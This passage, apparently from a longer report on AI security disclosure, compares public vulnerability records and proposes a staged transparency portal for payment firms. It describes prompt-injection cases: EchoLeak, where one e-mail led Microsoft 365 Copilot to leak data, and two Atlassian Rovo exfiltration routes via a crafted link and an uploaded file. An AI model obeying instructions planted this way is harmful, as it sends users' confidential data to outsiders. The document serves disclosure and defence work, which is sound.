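When a repair takes weeks, customers need a public record of what is wrong and, later, how much of it the firm has fixed. A transparency portal could provide this by listing findings with their dates and status. The EU's new reporting platform doesn't meet this need because its reports stay confidential. Several older kinds of public record already provide part of this information.

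### Four kinds of record

Project Zero is a team at Google that looks for vulnerabilities in widely used software, including Google's own. It gives vendors 90 days to fix what it reports. If a fix comes out in time, the team waits another 30 days before publishing the details, so that users can install the update. Otherwise it publishes at the deadline. A vendor who commits to a slightly late fix can get 14 more days, but the details still come out by day 120 (Google Project Zero, 2019, last updated July 2025).

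Since 29 July 2025 the team has also been publishing, as a trial, a short notice within about a week of each report. The notice names the vendor and the product and gives the report date and the deadline. Willis (2025) announced the trial to help firms further down the supply chain. A chip maker may fix its driver long before the phone makers that use it pass the fix on, and those phone makers may not know that a fix exists. A bank that buys its chatbot from a supplier is in much the same position.

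On 3 November 2026, Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* page listed 44 reports still within the deadline, 57 that vendors had fixed or otherwise closed, and six that were overdue. Five of the six overdue reports concerned Android or Google's Pixel phones, so the team applies the deadline to its own employer too. For 46 of the 57 closed reports, the team did not know when the fix first reached a user's device.

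Microsoft publishes CVE entries for some flaws in its hosted services after fixing them. A typical example is *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), about the AI assistant in Microsoft's office applications. It has a one-sentence description, a severity rating and a "No" in the field for known exploitation. Microsoft adds that users don't need to do anything and that "the purpose of this CVE is to provide further transparency".

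Companies may also run a trust centre, a website with security documents for customers and their auditors. Atlassian, which makes the work-tracking program Jira and the document program Confluence, offers a white paper on its trust centre about its AI assistant, Rovo. Atlassian says readers may need a one-time code and possibly a non-disclosure agreement. The paper covers Rovo's architecture, its access controls and what the outside model providers do with customers' data. It helps buyers understand how Rovo is supposed to work, but they would need a list of findings to learn what has gone wrong with it.

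An outsider can't easily tell whether any fintech lists individual AI findings in its trust centre, because a firm can keep part of the site behind an access code, as Atlassian does. The known details of the flaws at Bunq, Ramp and the bank Positive Security reported on came from security firms.

AI incident databases collect reports about any company's systems. Longpre and colleagues found that the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, a similar public collection, accept reports of both past harm and weaknesses that might cause harm. A third database, AVID, accepts only weaknesses. All three can make reports public, but none coordinates with other organisations. An entry could therefore stay unchanged for years after a vendor fixed the flaw, because nobody is responsible for checking.

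| Record | When an entry appears | What a reader learns | What is usually missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Zero notice | About a week after the report | Vendor, product, dates of report and deadline | Any detail until the deadline or 30 days after a fix |
| Microsoft CVE entry for a hosted service | After Microsoft has repaired the flaw | Type of flaw, severity, known exploitation | How long the flaw was open and what Microsoft changed |
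| Trust centre | No set time | How the firm protects data | Individual findings |
| AI incident database | When someone submits a report | What happened or could happen | Whether the vendor has repaired it |

### Why hosted AI flaws often get no CVE identifier

Customers have mostly used CVE identifiers to work out which update to install, so hosted services, where customers install nothing, seemed not to need them. Microsoft's *Anatomy of a cloud service security update* (2022) quotes a 2019 rule that allowed an identifier for a cloud flaw only if customers or other firms had to act to resolve it.

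According to Microsoft's *Toward greater transparency* (2024), the rules have since changed, and organisations that issue identifiers "SHOULD" now assign one if a vulnerability could cause significant harm, or if anyone other than the supplier has to act or assess the risk. Microsoft responded by promising entries for all critical vulnerabilities in its cloud services. It also marks them with a tag for hosted services, so customers who only want to know about updates can filter them out.

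But "SHOULD" is a recommendation, and the vendor itself often judges whether the harm is significant. OpenAI generally doesn't reserve identifiers for faults on its own servers. Prompt injections are also hard to catalogue because there may be no version number to enter and no complete fix to announce.

If a flaw has no identifier, a bank's security software can't match it against the bank's list of products. Staff who read two articles about the same assistant may be unable to tell whether the articles describe one flaw or two. Unless the vendor contacts them, they also don't know which dates to search in their logs for signs of an attack.

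### EchoLeak: what one public entry contained

In January 2025 the firm Aim Security found that a single e-mail could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak a company's confidential data. The recipient only had to use Copilot afterwards and did not have to click on anything. Aim reported the flaw, which it named EchoLeak, to Microsoft and kept it private.

Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, reports that Microsoft attempted a fix in April but found more problems in May. Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss told her that five months was "on the (very) high side". He attributed the delay partly to how new this kind of flaw was, since it took time to reach the right teams at Microsoft and explain it to them. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, date the complete repair to May. Microsoft made the repair on its own servers and said customers were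 unaffected.

Aim and Microsoft published on 11 June. Under Project Zero's rule, the 90-day deadline would have passed by 1 May. If Project Zero had accepted the April attempt as a fix, it would have published the details 30 days after that attempt, possibly before Microsoft had dealt with the further problems. A deadline that depends on a fix therefore works well only if somebody has checked the fix.

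The public entry, CVE-2025-32711, contains none of this history. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a copy of the full record, has a one-sentence description to the effect that an attacker could obtain information from Copilot over a network. The affected version is listed as a dash. Microsoft scored the severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database scored it at 7.5, partly because it assumed the damage would stay within Copilot.

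The entry was still useful because it gave everyone a common name for the flaw, Microsoft's confirmation that it was real, and a link to Aim's account. CISA added that it knew of no exploitation. But Microsoft's entry for the June 2026 Copilot flaw has the same title and almost the same description, so a customer cannot tell from the two entries whether an old weakness returned or someone found a new one.

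### Atlassian Rovo: two flaws, one confirmed fix

In 2026, two security firms published separate methods for making Rovo send a company's data to an outsider. The Hacker News (2026), a security news site, found no CVE identifier for either method as of 8 August.

Varonis' *RovoBlast* (2026) describes an attack in which clicking a link opened Rovo with the attacker's instructions already entered, and Rovo followed them with the user's access. The dates of the report and the fix are public because Atlassian takes reports through Bugcrowd, where a bounty record describes the same attack. The researcher loacker reported the flaw on 4 November 2025 in *One-Click Data Exfiltration via rovoChatPrompt URL Parameter (Confluence / Rovo)*. Atlassian accepted the report and paid $6,000 on 6 January 2026. It fixed the flaw on 8 July, and the researcher then checked that the fix worked.

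The fix took 246 days from the report and 183 from acceptance. Atlassian's *Security Bug Fix Policy* sets targets for all its cloud products, counted from the day the company verifies a flaw. A 2025 version allowed 14 days for critical flaws and 175 for the least serious ones. If acceptance in January counted as verification, the fix missed even the longest target, and Bugcrowd lists the flaw at its second-highest priority. Outsiders can make that comparison only because the record includes dates. Atlassian's summary on the record is just "Information Disclosure Vulnerability in Rovo".

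The other attack hid instructions in a file that the user uploaded. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* reports that the attack worked even when a company had switched off Rovo's web search, because a separate tool for opening web addresses stayed on. PromptArmor wrote to Atlassian on 23 May 2026 and received a case number two days later. It followed up twice, heard nothing more and published on 5 August, after 74 days, while the flaw was still unfixed. The Hacker News could not confirm that the flaw was later fixed.

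A customer who read "Resolved" on the Bugcrowd record could easily have concluded that Rovo no longer leaked data. The July fix stopped instructions from entering through a link. Neither Varonis nor PromptArmor says whether the fix affected instructions in a file, and PromptArmor found Rovo still vulnerable four weeks later. A useful status would have named the route Atlassian had closed.

Atlassian publishes a good deal about its other products. Its *Security Bulletin* (2026) for June lists CVE identifiers, with affected and fixed versions, for software that customers run themselves, and directs readers to a searchable disclosure portal. Its *Security Advisory Publishing Policy* promises advisories for critical flaws in those products, which exclude Rovo because Atlassian hosts it. Atlassian's *Report A Vulnerability* allows publication through the bounty only once a fix is in production,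 so researchers have no approved way to warn users of an unfixed flaw.

### What a portal could show at each stage

Suppose the payment firm from the earlier examples runs a portal, and a researcher reports the invoice attack, in which hidden text makes the assistant send out a shop's customer list. At each stage, the firm has to decide which details would help readers and which could help an attacker.

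| Stage | What the page can show | What to hold back | Who needs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received | The number of open reports and the age of the oldest | Product and type of flaw | Researchers deciding whether the firm answers; supervisors |
| Confirmed | Product, date, general kind of harm, anything customers can do | The attack text and how it gets in | Shopkeepers; firms that build on the assistant |
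| Mitigated | The route the firm closed, the dates of exposure, what remains possible | The attack text, and the supplier's name if its other customers are still exposed | Security staff who search their logs |
| Retested | Who tested, when, on which model, how many tries and how many successes | Any wording that still worked | Customers deciding whether to use the function again |
| Published | The attack, its cause, any sign of misuse, credit to the researcher | Customers' data, and details that endanger other firms | Other firms, researchers and customers comparing products |

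The first row shows less than Project Zero does because Project Zero verifies its own findings before announcing them, whereas a payment firm receives reports from anybody, and many will be wrong. A notice that names the firm's only assistant also reveals more than one that names Windows. The count is still informative, since on day 22 such a page at Ramp would have shown a report that nobody had answered for three weeks.

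At the confirmed stage, the most useful warning about the invoice attack would tell shopkeepers not to let the assistant process invoices from unfamiliar suppliers, but it would also show attackers how to get in. The firm can mostly avoid this problem by switching off the invoice function and explaining that it is repairing a security flaw, which protects shopkeepers without revealing the details.

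If the assistant gives the wrong deadline for disputing a card payment, publishing the details does not help an attacker. The firm can put them all on the page, along with the correct deadline, as soon as it confirms the error.

The dates of exposure matter most to business customers. The firm should give the earliest date on which the attack could have worked, or say that it doesn't know. The date of the report is a poor substitute, because an attacker may have found the flaw months before the researcher did. The entry also has to name the product. Blue41 removed one bank's name, so that bank's customers cannot look up what happened to their assistant.

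A new model can bring back an old weakness, so each entry needs the date of its latest retest and a way to return from the last stage to "confirmed".

### What "fixed" means when an attack works only sometimes

Suppose the invoice attack used to succeed in 40 of 100 tries. The firm trains its model to resist hidden instructions, and when an engineer repeats the attack 100 times, it never works. The firm would like to mark the finding "fixed" in the public record.

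If each attempt has a probability *p* of causing a leak, the chance of 100 attempts without a leak is (1 − *p*)^100, by the formula used earlier for the wrong dispute deadline. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3%, so the engineer can rule out only higher rates with 95% confidence. At 3%, 10,000 similar attempts would produce about 300 leaks. The true rate may be much lower, even zero, but the engineer cannot establish that from 100 attempts. Ruling out rates above 0.1% with the same confidence would take about 3,000 attempts without a leak.

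The calculation assumes that the tries are independent, that each has the same chance of success, and that real attacks will resemble the tests, against the same model with the same instructions and tools. Real attacks will probably differ from the tests, because after the repair an attacker will change the text until something works and then use only that version.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that one wording in 200 still works, and works half the time. A randomly chosen wording succeeds in only 0.25% of tries. An engineer who tests 100 random wordings once each has about a 78% chance of seeing no success, and her 3% limit is correct as an average over all wordings. But an attacker who tries 1,000 wordings on his own account has about a 92% chance of at least one success. If he sends that wording to 10,000 shops, he can expect about 5,000 leaks, compared with 300 at a 3% rate.

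Repeating the original text more times would not help much with this. The engineer learns more if the researcher, or a tester who did not design the repair, spends a few days trying to get around it. The portal entry should then describe the effort as well as the result, for example, "Two testers tried to bypass the change for three days and did not succeed."

A block in ordinary software is easier to judge because it does not depend on how the model responds. Data may still be able to leave another way, as it could through Rovo's separate tool for opening addresses. Microsoft's rule against loading pictures from unapproved sites did not stop the EchoLeak attack, because the attack sent its request through an approved Microsoft address.

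Public records would therefore be more accurate if they used "closed" and "reduced" instead of "fixed". "Closed" would mean that ordinary software blocks a named route, whatever the model does. "Reduced" would mean that the attack has become less likely to succeed, and the record would include the number of tries and the date. The record of the invoice flaw might use both words, since the firm has closed the route to outside addresses and reduced the chance that hidden text misleads the assistant.

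### Whether to list flaws before they are fixed

Project Zero's experience is the best evidence that publicity, or the threat of it, speeds up repairs. For over a decade before the team existed, its researchers let vendors choose when to publish. Many fixes took more than six months, and some flaws were never fixed. By July 2025, vendors had fixed 95.5% of the team's 2,131 findings within its deadlines. One vendor's response became 40% faster over seven years. These are the team's own figures, and vendors may have improved for other reasons. The figures also measure the effect of deadlines and predate the early notices, so they can't show whether an early notice alone speeds up repairs.

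A listing can also help customers protect themselves. Atlassian switches Rovo on by default for its paid plans, but administrators can block it for particular apps. Companies that relied on the web search setting for protection had no reason to do more until PromptArmor reported that it did not protect them.

The main argument against listing findings publicly is that it helps attackers. Google Project Zero replies that publishing a few unfixed flaws makes little difference in the short term. Its reports usually cover only one part of a working attack, and anyone skilled enough to build the rest could probably have managed without the report. This argument is persuasive for memory errors in a phone's video software, but not for most AI assistants. The team itself observes that opportunistic attackers wait for design and logic flaws that take little extra work to exploit. A prompt injection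 can be a paragraph of ordinary English that anyone can copy into a file, so publishing it before the flaw is fixed is much more dangerous than publishing a memory error.

A notice without details is less risky, and Willis calls it "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers", but it can still help them in some cases. A commenter in *Policy and Disclosure* (2025), a Hacker News discussion of the new rule, pointed out that a small open-source project may make only a handful of changes in 90 days that could concern security. Anyone who knows that a fix is coming can watch for it and work backwards to the flaw, as someone did with Dirty Frag. This is harder with a hosted assistant, but if a bank has only one, a notice about it still shows attackers where to start looking. How much this matters depends on how likely they are to find the flaw anyway, which is also the central question in the dispute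 over embargoes.

Requiring a firm to list every confirmed flaw also gives it a reason to confirm fewer. It can call a finding expected behaviour, close it as a duplicate or test its own assistant less. Project Zero has a good way to discourage the first of these. If a vendor decides not to repair a reported flaw, the team publishes the technical details with the status "WontFix" and its own assessment of the vendor's reasons. Vendors can no longer keep a finding quiet by dismissing it, and the team says they now assess its reports much more carefully. This supports the rule suggested in Notion's case, that researchers may publish reports a firm has closed as "not applicable".

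A payment firm should probably publish the number of open reports from the start, and list a confirmed flaw as soon as customers can do something about it. If they can do nothing, the firm should list the flaw on a date it sets when the report arrives, for the same reason that an embargo needs an end date. The firm can keep the attack text private until it has closed the route by which data leaves.

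A bank with 40 entries on its portal looks worse than a bank with none, but the second may have none because it tested too little. Supervisors and business customers who compare portals should therefore ask how much testing the firms with few entries have done.
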